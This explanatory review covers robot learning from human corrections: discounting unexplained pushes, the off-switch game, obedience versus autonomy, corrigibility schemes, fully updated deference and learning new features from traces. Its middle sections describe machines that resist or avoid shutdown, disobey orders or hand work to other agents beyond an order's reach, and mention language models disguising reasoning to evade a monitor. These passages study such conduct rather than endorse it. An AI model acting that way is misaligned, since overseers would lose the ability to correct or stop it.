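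s = p × exp(−θ′·ΔΦ) ÷ [p × exp(−θ′·ΔΦ) + (1 − p) × N(ΔΦ)]

The exponential comes from the standard update and measures how well the new weights account for the change in the features. N, a bell curve centred on zero, describes the changes that unexplained pushes produce by accident. Since θ′ appears on both sides of the update, the software has to solve for it numerically.

These feature likelihoods can matter a great deal. With height as the only feature, a bell curve whose precision ν is 1, and p = 0.1, the factor s is about 0.39, and the weight on height rises to about 0.2. For s to fall to 0.1, p would have to be about 0.02. Bobu and colleagues point out that the discount disappears if ν is very small or very large, because N(ΔΦ) then approaches zero and s approaches 1. They had to set ν by hand, using the labelled pushes.

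Even a strong discount only slows the drift in the weights. At s = 0.1, thirty sideways pushes raise the weight on height to 1.5, the same value that three pushes produced under the standard update. The slower joint calculation can avoid this drift when one β applies to every push, because evidence for a low β accumulates. The fast algorithm computes a new β̂ for each push, so it discounts the hundredth unexplained push no more than the first.

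### Testing the estimate on recorded pushes

Bobu and colleagues first checked whether they could use β̂ to distinguish the two kinds of push. They asked twelve people to push a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup along a fixed path, to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. The arm yielded to the pushes but did not learn, and each person pushed only once per run.

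The researchers then calculated what β̂ would have been if the software had included different subsets of the features. On average, β̂ was significantly higher when the software had the feature that the person meant to correct (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Differences in strength or skill between people could not produce this result, because the same recorded push could count as explained in one calculation and unexplained in another. β̂ was close to zero for unexplained pushes and varied widely for explained ones. The unexplained pushes also changed the known features considerably, so a robot using the standard update would have learned something false from them.

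The result supports the idea behind β̂ but does not show that the software can classify a single push reliably. An F value of 9.91 with 521 degrees of freedom means the presence of the feature accounted for only about 2% of the variation in β̂ that the test considered. That figure probably understates how useful β̂ is, because the formula gives enormous values for nearly perfect pushes, which add a lot of variation. Still, an engineer cannot work out from a difference in averages how many good corrections the robot would discount or how many misleading ones it would accept.

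### What happened when the robot learned

Another 12 people then corrected the arm while it was learning. The study used a 2 × 2 design to compare the standard update with the discounted one, both when the software had the feature that needed correcting and when it lacked it. In two of the four tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the software had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other.

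The researchers showed each participant the faulty path and then the path they wanted the robot to follow. Participants had a practice round and two recorded rounds with each rule, in random order, and did not know how either rule worked. In the tasks where the feature was missing, the researchers also asked participants to correct any unwanted changes that appeared along the way.

The main measure was regret, defined as the gap between the feature totals of the robot's path and those of the desired path. Regret was significantly lower with the discounted rule when the software lacked the feature (p = 0.001). When the software had the feature, the two rules showed no detectable difference in regret (p = 0.9991).

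The weights followed a similar pattern. Bobu and colleagues measured the total distance the weights moved during learning, since a long path suggests that they were swinging back and forth. The path was significantly shorter under the discounted rule when the feature was missing (p = 0.0025), but the difference was not significant when the feature was present (p = 0.1584).

These results count against the worry that discounting would make the robot ignore good corrections and become harder to teach. But with only 12 people, the study could have missed a small loss. The participants had also practised and had just seen the path they were supposed to teach, so their pushes may have been clearer than those of someone correcting a robot at home.

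In the survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the discounted rule (p = 0.0046), on a scale with items such as "I had to undo corrections that I gave the robot." Their ratings of whether the robot completed the task (p = 0.348) and understood what they wanted (p = 0.46) did not differ significantly between the rules.

Bobu and colleagues state that the method reduces unintended learning but does not teach the robot the behaviour the person wanted. It cannot teach that behaviour when the robot lacks the relevant feature. In the cup example, the robot no longer infers that the woman likes low cups, but it still does not learn that she wants more room.

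### The need for labelled pushes

The discounted rule had an advantage in this study that it would lack in most homes. The software learned what an unexplained push looks like from labelled pushes on the same kind of arm, also carrying a cup, by people who were correcting the cup's height, angle or distance from them. Height and angle were also the features that the researchers removed in the user study, so the examples included the same kinds of corrections that the software would later fail to explain. The manufacturer of a household robot can't collect examples for a feature that nobody has thought of, and would have to hope that pushes about unknown concerns resemble the unexplained pushes it has already collected.

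Some labelling seems hard to avoid, because β̂ has no natural scale. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a different calibration procedure, in which the person is given a known reward function and gives feedback as if it were their own. The software then picks the β that makes this feedback most probable. This β measures how closely the person's feedback generally follows a known objective, which could help in judging a later push, but the procedure takes up the person's time before the robot has done anything useful. The paper presents it as a simple research tool rather than a practical way to set up a robot.

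Bobu and colleagues also note that they tested only motion planning tasks with a few features. They did not measure how much performance the fast algorithm loses by approximating the full joint calculation.

### The price when the features are right

Discounting can also slow learning in a robot that has all the features it needs. Someone who means to lower the cup but pushes at an awkward angle wastes effort, just as the woman in the cup example does, so β̂ is low and the robot learns less than it should. For this reason, Mehta and colleagues warn that a robot may learn nothing from a very clumsy person.

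Mehta and colleagues' user study favoured StROL over a discounting rule, but it did not test the standard update, so it does not show that people would have done better without any discounting. In a test with 250 simulated drivers, StROL and the discounting rule did not differ significantly when the drivers behaved much more erratically than was assumed in StROL's training (p = 0.98).

The two sets of experiments are broadly consistent. Discounting helped when a feature was missing and did not measurably hurt performance when practised people corrected a feature the robot had. A method that learned about people's clumsiness in advance did better when the robot's features were complete. An engineer choosing between the two methods has to judge whether users are more likely to push badly or to want something the robot cannot represent.

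Besides effort, a robot could use the timing of corrections as evidence. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) and Wang's *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) both cite Bobu and colleagues' work on corrections that a robot's model may not explain, and both add information about when people step in. Using 876 corrections from 120 people, Wang found that the robot's behaviour before an intervention was a good predictor of when people would intervene. Wang did not test missing objectives, but if a person always pushes just as the cup nears their body, the timing might show that the pushes are deliberate even though the robot cannot explain them.

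### Handing back control

A robot can also use the same estimate to decide how much to help. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick or keyboard while software guesses their goal from a list and adjusts their commands to help them reach it. If their goal is not on the list, the adjustments pull the arm towards the wrong place.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, compute a β̂ for each known goal by comparing the cost of the person's path so far, plus the cheapest way to finish, with the cheapest path from the start. The person's share of control is then

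person's share = min(1, 1 ÷ β̂ of the most likely goal)

At β̂ = 5, the person has 20% of the control and the software has 80%. At β̂ = 1 or below, the person has all of it.

They demonstrated the difference between probability and confidence by steering a simulated arm perfectly towards a goal that was not on the list. The probability of one listed goal quickly rose to almost 1 because that goal fitted the movement better than the other listed goals. A system that relied on this probability would have taken over and steered to the wrong goal. The confidence estimate β̂ stayed low for every listed goal, so the confidence-based system left the person in full control.

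Eleven people then tried the system with a simulated arm. On two tasks missing from its list, reaching an unknown goal and pouring from a cup, they pressed fewer keys (p = 0.0005) and stayed closer to the intended path (p = 0.005) than with a standard assistant that did not estimate β. The standard assistant produced smoother movements in the pouring task, but apparently only because it forced people towards a wrong goal and stopped them from pouring.

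On these tasks the confidence-based system performed about as well as no assistance. Discounting kept it from giving harmful help, but it didn't give useful help, and people rated it poorly, until they had demonstrated the new tasks and the system had learned them.

### What to do when confidence is low

Learning less is only one possible response to a low β. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone, such as by carrying an object together, could stop and ask for clarification if the most probable β is below a set threshold for every θ. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) recommends this where a misunderstanding could be critical. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) uses a similar threshold to decide when the robot should start learning a new feature.

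A robot that already knows its task and is only accommodating a person's preferences could dismiss a correction it cannot explain and carry on. But it might also dismiss clumsy corrections that it could have learned from, and the person may then have to push again. The threshold therefore matters more for this robot than for one that asks, since an unnecessary question takes only a moment of the person's time.

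The robot can also plan cautiously, by choosing the path with the lowest expected cost given its remaining uncertainty. In the two-candidate example, after a single sideways push, the learner with a fixed β assigned 81% probability to "keep it low" and 19% to "keep it high", for an average weight on height of about 0.62. The learner that also considered β = 0 assigned them 53% and 47%, for an average weight of only about 0.05, so its plan would hardly change. The scaled update approximates this option, which is the one Bobu and colleagues tested with people. They also describe a variant that multiplies each candidate's cost by its β before averaging, which gives priority to the parts of the task the robot is surest about.

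In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu (2023) later treated low confidence as a sign that the robot and the person represent the task differently, and argued that they should work towards a shared representation. On that view, discounting is a stopgap that protects what the robot has already learned until someone can teach it the missing feature.

How well discounting works as a stopgap depends on the plan the robot falls back on. Whether the robot dismisses the woman's push or plans cautiously, it keeps roughly the objective that produced the path she was trying to change. Discounting affects only what the robot learns, so the arm still gives way while she pushes. When she lets go, it carries the cup back towards her, much as an arm that never learned from pushes would, so she has to hold the arm away until it reaches the table.

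## The case for obeying corrections the learner cannot explain

The arm discounts the woman's sideways push because no objective in its hypothesis space explains the push well. But that poor fit is a sign that the hypothesis space is wrong. The woman can see how close the cup is to her body, which the software cannot. The robot may therefore have especially good reason to obey a correction it cannot explain, since the person probably knows something about the task that the robot cannot represent.

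This argument grew out of research on off switches, where a machine that ignores people could do the most harm.

### The off-switch game

A machine that treats its objective as settled usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because if it expects to score well, being switched off can only lower its score. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would give a robot a reason to leave its off switch working.

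In their game, the robot has a plan worth U to the person, where U may be negative. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot tries to maximise the value to the person, but it has only a probability distribution over U.

Suppose the robot gives an 80% chance to U = 10 and a 20% chance to U = −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting for someone who always decides correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she stops the plan whenever it is bad. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. With such a person, the general rule is

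gain from waiting = the smaller of P(U > 0) × (average gain when U > 0) and P(U < 0) × (average loss when U < 0)

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice. The person's decision must depend on U, so the robot gains nothing by waiting for a random interruption, such as a lightning strike.

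People also make mistakes. The same paper describes a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and calls it irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. If the person in the example above decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below a third. A more confident robot should tolerate fewer mistakes. If it gives 99% to U = 10 and 1% to U = −20, waiting is better only if she errs less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is certain of U has reason to wait only for someone who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar result in a version where the person first signals their preferences. If the person is imperfectly rational, only an uncertain robot will leave its switch working.

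Designers cannot solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

The robot also has to be uncertain about the right thing. In the first version of the cup example, after a hundred pushes, the arm's odds were about 6,200 to 1 in favour of "keep the cup low". Under that candidate, a low path close to the woman's body is a good plan, so by its own calculation the arm gains almost nothing by waiting for her to object. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a misspecified model to later work.

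### What obedience costs

Milli and colleagues took up that question in 2017. In their model, a person gives the robot an order at every step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot also learns the person's objective from the orders. They measured two things:

obedience = probability that the robot does what the person ordered

autonomy advantage = average of (reward for the robot's action − reward for the ordered action)

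The rewards come from the person's true objective. A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

If the robot's model is right, it can do better by sometimes disobeying. The best robot treats each order as information about the weights θ, then takes the action with the highest reward under its average estimate of them. Milli and colleagues proved that on average this robot never does worse than one that always obeys, because following the order is always one of its options. The two robots behave identically only if the person never errs.

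With enough orders, any learner whose estimate converges on the true θ reaches the largest possible advantage. Suppose a person orders the best available path 80% of the time, and following a bad order loses 5 points. A robot that has learned the person's objective follows the good orders and overrides the bad ones, so its obedience is 0.8 and its advantage averages 1 point per order. If the person errs more often, the robot can gain more by overriding bad orders, but it also learns the objective more slowly.

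### When a feature is missing

These guarantees require the true objective to be in the hypothesis space. If it is outside that space, the robot may be unable to follow an order no matter how often the person repeats it.

Suppose the arm can choose among ten paths at different heights, and height is its only feature. A positive weight penalizes height and makes the lowest path best, while a negative weight rewards height and makes the highest path best. No weight singles out any of the eight paths in between. If the woman orders one of these because it gives her more room, the arm will take the highest or the lowest path instead. Milli and colleagues proved more generally that a robot acting on its learned weights never carries out an order unless some candidate set of weights makes it the best action.

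They then ran simulations with ten actions, ten features and a noisy person. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with exactly the right features, and it still eventually reached the maximum advantage. Its hypothesis space still contained the true objective, which gives the extra features a weight of zero. A robot that lacked some of the right features was less obedient than it should have been. Its autonomy advantage could become negative, a "rebellion regret", which means the person would have been better off with a robot that followed every order.

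The contrast arises because each extra feature gives the robot another way to make sense of an order. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err towards too many features.

They also found that the method of estimating θ affects obedience. A maximum-likelihood learner picks the weights that make the orders most probable and uses no prior. It follows a person's first order whenever some candidate weights can explain it, as long as the designer allows large enough weights. A learner with a prior may override that order, because the prior can outweigh a single order. The maximum-likelihood learner also takes the same actions if its designer has the wrong value of β, because the error rescales all the weights by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking of actions. The theoretically optimal learner lacks this protection, so the cruder maximum-likelihood method may be safer when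 the model is misspecified.

### Watching the first ten orders

Milli and colleagues used this property of the maximum-likelihood learner to build a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders whatever it infers from them. For each order, it fits the weights to that order alone and checks whether the ordered action is the best one under those weights. If the model is right, nearly every order should pass. If the share that passes is noticeably below one, the robot concludes that its features are inadequate and goes on obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate.

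In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than the ordinary learner when features were missing, and just as well when they were not. The test would also work on the arm with ten paths. If the woman's orders have nothing to do with height, only about two in ten will happen to be for the highest or lowest path and so pass, and the arm would stay obedient.

But the test gets weaker as the robot gains features. With ten actions and nine features that vary independently, every action is the best under some setting of the weights, so every order passes. A robot with nine of the ten relevant features would then pass even if the person cared mostly about the tenth.

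The test, like the β̂ method, detects corrections that fit no candidate well. Bobu and colleagues' robot responds to such a correction by learning less, while a robot using this test can no longer disobey. Zurek and colleagues' shared-control assistant is close to the second approach, since it returns control to the user when no listed goal fits.

### A sign error

Carey (2017) argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot should not have to work out whether to obey a shutdown order. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows fully.

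Carey's first game has a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, while the robot initially thinks each is equally likely. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which would make the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The robot doesn't know that such an error is possible.

| Robot's reward function | θ | Probability | Risky action, as the robot scores it | Risky action, true value |
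|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | 2 | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | −50 | −50 |
| Sign error | 0 | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| Sign error | 1 | 5% | 54 | −50 |

The faulty robot can learn about θ from the person's orders, but it scores the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders. In the last row of the table, this loses 50. A 5% chance of losing 50 contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9, and the person loses on average whatever she does.

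A shutdown order does not help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because shutting down is worth 0 and every value of θ gives the faulty robot a higher score for carrying on. If its designers instead hard-code it to shut down on command, the person can first order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot heads for the risky one. A working robot then yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

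Carey chose these numbers to produce the failure, so the games show that it can happen but not how common it would be. A sign error is a different fault from a missing feature, but in both cases the robot is choosing among candidate objectives that all lead to the same wrong action, so learning which one fits best cannot change what it does.

Carey also criticised the test of the first ten orders. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the person orders the good one every time. The robot records identical orders, predicts them perfectly and passes the test, then performs the bad action repeatedly. If the good action was shutting down, the robot could ignore the order for ever. The test can detect a missing objective only if that objective affects the robot's own record of people's orders.

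### Keeping the switch connected

A hard-coded shutdown works only if someone can use it. In another of Carey's games, the robot can take a route where nobody can switch it off. The faulty robot expects to score well by continuing, so it takes that route, and the expected loss returns.

If the robot gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts itself down even when it is working properly, and does nothing useful. A scheme called utility indifference instead gives it exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. The robot then lets people switch it off if avoiding the switch would reduce its reward at all. But if avoidance brings even a small benefit, for example because the robot can reuse the switch's parts, it still avoids the switch. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small module that overrides everything else and is simple enough for engineers to verify,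 and that the robot should have no incentive to damage it.

Researchers call a machine corrigible if it accepts correction in this broader sense. By the 2015 definition from Soares and colleagues, quoted in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), a corrigible machine lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not try to deceive or manipulate them, and repairs or reports broken safety measures. Any new agent it creates must also be corrigible. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains why good intentions do not automatically make a machine corrigible. Under the conditions of one recent model, an agent that expects to do more good by staying on will prevent its own shutdown.

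Carey and Everitt also show that obedience alone is not enough. They require the person to be vigilant, asking for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and the machine to be cautious, so that shutting it down never does harm. Without caution, a machine could make itself indispensable and then promise to obey without risking shutdown. They prove that when all three conditions hold, the machine leaves people no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline. However, the simplest way to guarantee vigilance and caution requires the person's true objective as an input, and a designer who had that objective would have little need for an off switch.

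More recent proposals try to secure obedience without relying on the objective being right. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts by giving the agent a free way to refuse any update or shutdown, and then rewards each choice according to

new reward = expected return under the old goal if the agent refused + a small bonus if it accepts

The agent considers only the reward for its current choice. If it accepts a correction, it gets credit as though it had refused, so it loses nothing, and the bonus makes accepting the better choice. It also has no reason to take a detour to disable the switch, because that would lower the first term. In grid worlds, Hudson found that standard training produced agents that resisted updates and that the new reward prevented this. In an experiment with language models, instructions based on the same idea sharply reduced how often the models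 disguised their reasoning to evade a monitor and avoid shutdown.

Since the method works with nearly any goal, the agent can accept a correction even when its goal gives it no reason to. The method would not stop a robot that benefits from taking the switch apart, because the robot gets that benefit whether or not it accepts updates. Hudson notes that designers must ensure that any interference with the update channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

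Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, scores deference and access to the off switch separately from the task and gives them priority, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh them. This method treats obedience as a requirement in its own right, whereas the robot in the off-switch game obeys because, and only as long as, it expects the person to be right.

### When the learner has finished learning

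A robot in the off-switch game defers to a person because the person can tell it something it does not know. If it can also learn by watching people, it may soon have no reason to defer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as an objection to the research programme of Russell's group at Berkeley, which aims to build machines that are unsure what people want.

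In an example with made-up numbers, a capable machine gives three objectives equal probability of being the right one. Pursuing the right objective scores 10, and pursuing a wrong one scores 0. If the machine shuts down, people score 6 on their own. Acting on a guess has an expected score of about 3.3, so the machine should shut down if those are its only two options. But it could also avoid shutdown, watch people until it is 90% sure of the right objective, and then act for an expected score of 9. Because 9 is more than 6, a machine that plans ahead has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

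Designers cannot avoid this problem by making people's behaviour uninformative. The machine had a reason to defer only because it expected people's actions to reflect the right objective, and it can learn from any actions that do. Designers could point out that people would probably repair the machine and restart it, which makes shutdown more attractive than the score of 6 implies. How much this helps depends on whether the repaired machine's actions would have any value under the machine's present objective.

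If one of the three objectives is right, people may not mind the machine's resistance, since the machine will serve them better than they could serve themselves. The danger is greater if all three are wrong, because the machine will learn everything it can, settle on a wrong objective and then have no reason to defer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of a machine that has set out to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It does not know which colour that is, but learning the answer would not make it stop.

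Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that the objection blames uncertainty for a different fault. In the objection's standard example, the machine gives zero probability to what people really want. Once the true objective has some probability, they argue, a machine that resists shutdown is either correct, in which case shutting it down would be bad for people by their own standards, or mistaken, and a more capable machine should make fewer such mistakes. Developers would still have to find a set of candidate objectives that includes the true one, and keep the machine's beliefs accurate even when competitors do not bother. In principle the set could include every objective that a computer program can express, but reasoning over so many candidates may be far beyond any real system.

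Critics answer that this reply assumes a learner that would reach the right objective given unlimited data. They want corrigible machines because they doubt that anyone can specify such a learner. If uncertainty produces good behaviour only in such a learner, it cannot substitute for one. They accept that uncertainty may help while machines still have a lot to learn, and that research on human behaviour might keep improving the candidates fast enough.

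The critics have the stronger argument when the true objective is outside the learner's hypothesis space, because the defence starts by adding that objective back. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly concludes from Carey's games that a machine with a wrong prior can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent such resistance. It also describes a different approach, attributed to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which training rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown. This might make corrigibility a stable tendency of the machine, regardless of how uncertain it is about the objective.

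A robot can also become too confident to correct long before it has finished learning, even with the right goal in its set. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. The person wants shape A, for which the next block must go on the side. For shape B it could go on the side or on top. If the robot's starting probability for A is b, a block on the side raises it to

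2b ÷ (1 + b)

At b = 0.3 this is only 0.46, so the robot still aims for B and puts the last block on top, which completes B. If the person puts the block on top instead, the robot puts the last one on the side and again completes B. Whenever the robot starts with more than two-thirds of its probability on B, neither of the person's moves can prevent the wrong shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that people choose moves partly to inform it. That helps only if the person's goal is one of the robot's candidates. They also left stranger moves out of the analysis, such as putting a block far from the others, because such moves are exponentially less likely whichever shape the person wants. They add that a robot seeing such a move would typically lose confidence in its model and choose not to act. If so, the person's best way to prevent a mistake would be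 to make a move the robot cannot explain.

### Complying without generalising

When the correction is a push, a robot can follow both the advice to obey unexplained corrections and the advice to discount them, because complying and learning are separate. The arm can give way completely under the woman's hand without changing the weight it gives to height.

Orseau and Armstrong separated obedience from learning in a similar way in 2016. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the result, certain learning algorithms can find the best policy for a given reward as though nobody had interrupted them, as long as interruptions are not too frequent. A person can then take control for the moment without distorting what the machine learns.

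This combination is attractive for a robot arm working beside a person, because yielding to a clumsy push usually does little harm and discounting the push limits what the robot wrongly learns from it. Obedience is riskier in other settings. Milli and colleagues contrast a car owner who takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in the snow with a child who switches on manual driving by accident. They suggest that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience while their models remain unreliable.

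The combination works only if the correction completely specifies the behaviour, as a push does while it lasts. The woman probably also wants the cup to stay away from her after she lets go. The arm could keep the same sideways distance from its planned path until the task ends, but that assumes the same shift suits every later point, including places where another person is sitting on that side.

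An order about future conduct makes the problem worse. Suppose she tells the arm, "Don't carry cups past me like that again." The next day she is in a different chair and the arm must follow a different path. To comply, it must decide whether the new path is "like that", and height is the only feature it can use to compare them. It could avoid repeating exactly the same path, which would rarely help her, or refuse to carry cups at all, which is far more than she asked. Any rule in between requires the arm to generalise from her order, which it can't do correctly without the feature it lacks. Complying with this order therefore requires learning from it, so a robot that discounts the lesson also fails to follow the order.

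Shutdown raises a different difficulty, because a single order rules out everything the robot might have done afterwards. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds. The robot proposes an action, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers from the order that the action was bad, but disobeys it and stays on so that it can propose something better in the next round.

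Giving the person a separate "wait" command solves this version, since an order to shut down then means that no other action is worth trying. But the robot must still trust the person's judgement. If people wrongly order a shutdown 10% of the time, and the robot allows for this, it may sometimes ignore them. Asking about one small action at a time would reduce their mistakes, but few people would keep an assistant that asked so often. The failures described in the article are somewhat reassuring, because the robots usually pause or ask again and are unlikely to go ahead with the plan that the person has just rejected.

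Whether a shutdown order works also depends on what the robot did before the order arrived. Carey and Everitt distinguish whether the robot obeys from whether the whole system stops, including any other agents the robot has set to work. A robot with the wrong objective may obey the order and switch itself off after it has already passed its job to another machine that the order does not reach.

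## The case for asking what the correction meant

Whether a robot ignores a person's push or obeys it just that once, it still lacks the feature it needs, which the person could supply. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* therefore has the robot ask about corrections it can't explain, assuming that someone who has just corrected a robot knows what they were trying to correct.

Until then, a robot that detected a gap in its features could only skip the update or stop the task, according to Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*.

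### What to ask for

The robot could ask her to score each position of the cup, such as 0.7 for slightly too close. But it would need many scores, and people are unreliable at giving them. It could also ask her to demonstrate the whole task, and fit a neural network that turns raw positions directly into a reward. This is called deep inverse reinforcement learning, but many rewards fit the same few demonstrations. After one demonstration of carrying a cup around a laptop, the robot might conclude that she likes curved paths. Good demonstrations also avoid bad positions, so they contain little information about what makes those positions bad.

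*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* asks for a narrower input, called a feature trace. The person guides the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, so that the feature decreases throughout the motion. The woman would start with the cup right beside her body and draw the arm outwards until she felt comfortable. She would repeat this from other heights and in other directions, because repeating the same trace would teach the robot nothing more. She doesn't have to carry the cup to the table or think about its height.

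### From traces to a new feature

When β̂ for her push falls below a threshold, the robot asks for a set number of traces, usually ten in the experiments.

The software turns the traces into comparisons. Any earlier position on a trace should have more of the feature than any later one, so a trace with 30 positions yields 435 ordered pairs, and ten such traces yield 4,350. A small neural network φ then learns to give each position a value. The training uses the Boltzmann model again, this time for pairs of positions:

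P(position s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) ÷ [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

If the network gives s a value of 0.9 and s′ a value of 0.1, this probability is 69%. Training adjusts the network to make the ordered pairs as probable as possible. Because the model is probabilistic, a trace is still useful if it briefly moves in the wrong direction.

Ordering alone would let one trace run from 0.9 to 0.5 and another from 0.4 to 0. The software therefore also pairs the starting points of different traces, does the same with the end points, and penalises the network if the two positions in a pair get different values. Ten traces give only 90 such pairs, so the researchers gave them extra weight in training. People can also label a trace that starts or ends partway along the scale.

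The software adds the new feature to the robot's list with a weight of zero, then goes back to the push that started the process. It applies the standard update, but only to the feature that changed most, which is now closeness to the woman's body. The robot therefore learns from the push to keep cups away from her, whereas the original robot learned to keep them low.

### How well people can teach a feature

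The researchers first taught six features to a seven-jointed arm themselves. These ranged from height above the table to a feature that was highest above either of two objects and somewhat lower between them. They then compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 positions within the arm's reach, many far from any trace. The errors were much smaller than those of an untrained network (F(1,113) = 372.01, p < 0.0001). Four traces were enough for height and for distance from a laptop, but the two-object feature needed more.

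They next compared the method with deep inverse reinforcement learning on three tasks, each missing one feature: distance from a laptop, height above the table, or distance from a person, with more room needed in front of the person than at the side. The comparison favored the older method, because its network had access to the known features, its demonstrations covered a wide range of starting points and goals, and each demonstration contained more positions than a trace did. The reward learned from traces was still closer to the true one at every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.53, p < 0.0001). It also produced better paths between 100 random pairs of start and end points (F(1,596) = 14.98, p = 0.0001). The older method did not improve steadily with more demonstrations, though the researchers acknowledge that far more data might have closed the gap.

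Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features, with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, the study ran online, and participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse, which several found frustrating. Their features were less accurate than the researchers' own, but not significantly so (p = 0.096), and both sets were far better than untrained networks. When the software added one of the participants' features to those it already had, the resulting reward still outperformed deep inverse reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations on the real arm (F(1,62) = 41.25, p < 0.0001).

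These results show that people can teach a feature once they know which one to teach. The researchers had told participants what the feature was, and experts supplied the pushes that set its weight. No participant went through the whole sequence of disliking a path, pushing the arm, answering its request and seeing it improve. Someone who pushes the arm because it makes her uneasy may not know whether the problem is its distance, speed or angle of approach. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* acknowledges that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract for people to know how to teach.

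The advantage also depends on how much the robot already knows. Bobu and colleagues extended the method in 2022 to robots that start with no features and learn each one from traces. The extended method again did better than deep inverse reinforcement learning on the harder tasks when the researchers provided the traces, but it had no reliable advantage when study participants taught the features in the simulator. One noisy feature among several good ones seems to do little damage, but a reward built entirely from noisy features may be no better than one learned from demonstrations alone.

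### Asking about features the person neglected

A robot can also look for gaps in its objective before anyone has to correct it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee past a laptop. She keeps the cup upright every time, but her distance from the laptop varies widely. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have had too much else to attend to.

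The usual model has a single β for everything a person does. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own, so that β_i measures how consistently the demonstrations reflect feature i. In terms of rewards, where a positive weight favours a feature,

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁ × feature 1 + β₂θ₂ × feature 2 + …)

The weight θ_i and the attention β_i appear only as a product. Someone who cares about the laptop with a weight of 2 but pays it no attention has β_iθ_i = 0 × 2 = 0. Someone who attends closely, with β_i = 3, but has no preference has 3 × 0 = 0. The two people are equally likely to produce any set of demonstrations, so more demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Asking a question can distinguish them because it changes β_i. If both people now attend to the laptop with β_i = 3, the products become 6 and 0. The first person's paths will start to keep a consistent distance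 from the laptop, while the second person's will continue to vary.

To decide what to ask about, Merker and colleagues measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. Because features differ in scale, the researchers first simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible combination of features, and record how much each feature varies when the demonstrators attend to it and when they do not. They then use Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features that best accounts for the variation in the real demonstrations. A language model removes features that most people would consider irrelevant to the task, since these vary too and asking about them would waste the person's time.

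The robot then names the feature, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. When it combines the old and new demonstrations, it assigns the neglected feature a low β in the old set and a high β in the new one. It does the opposite for the other features.

A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more on request. Asking about the features the method had flagged recovered the true reward faster than asking about random ones, and worked nearly as well as asking about the features the person had really neglected. How much it helped depended on the feature. Neglecting the cup's height did little harm, because paths that were good in other respects often happened to be low too.

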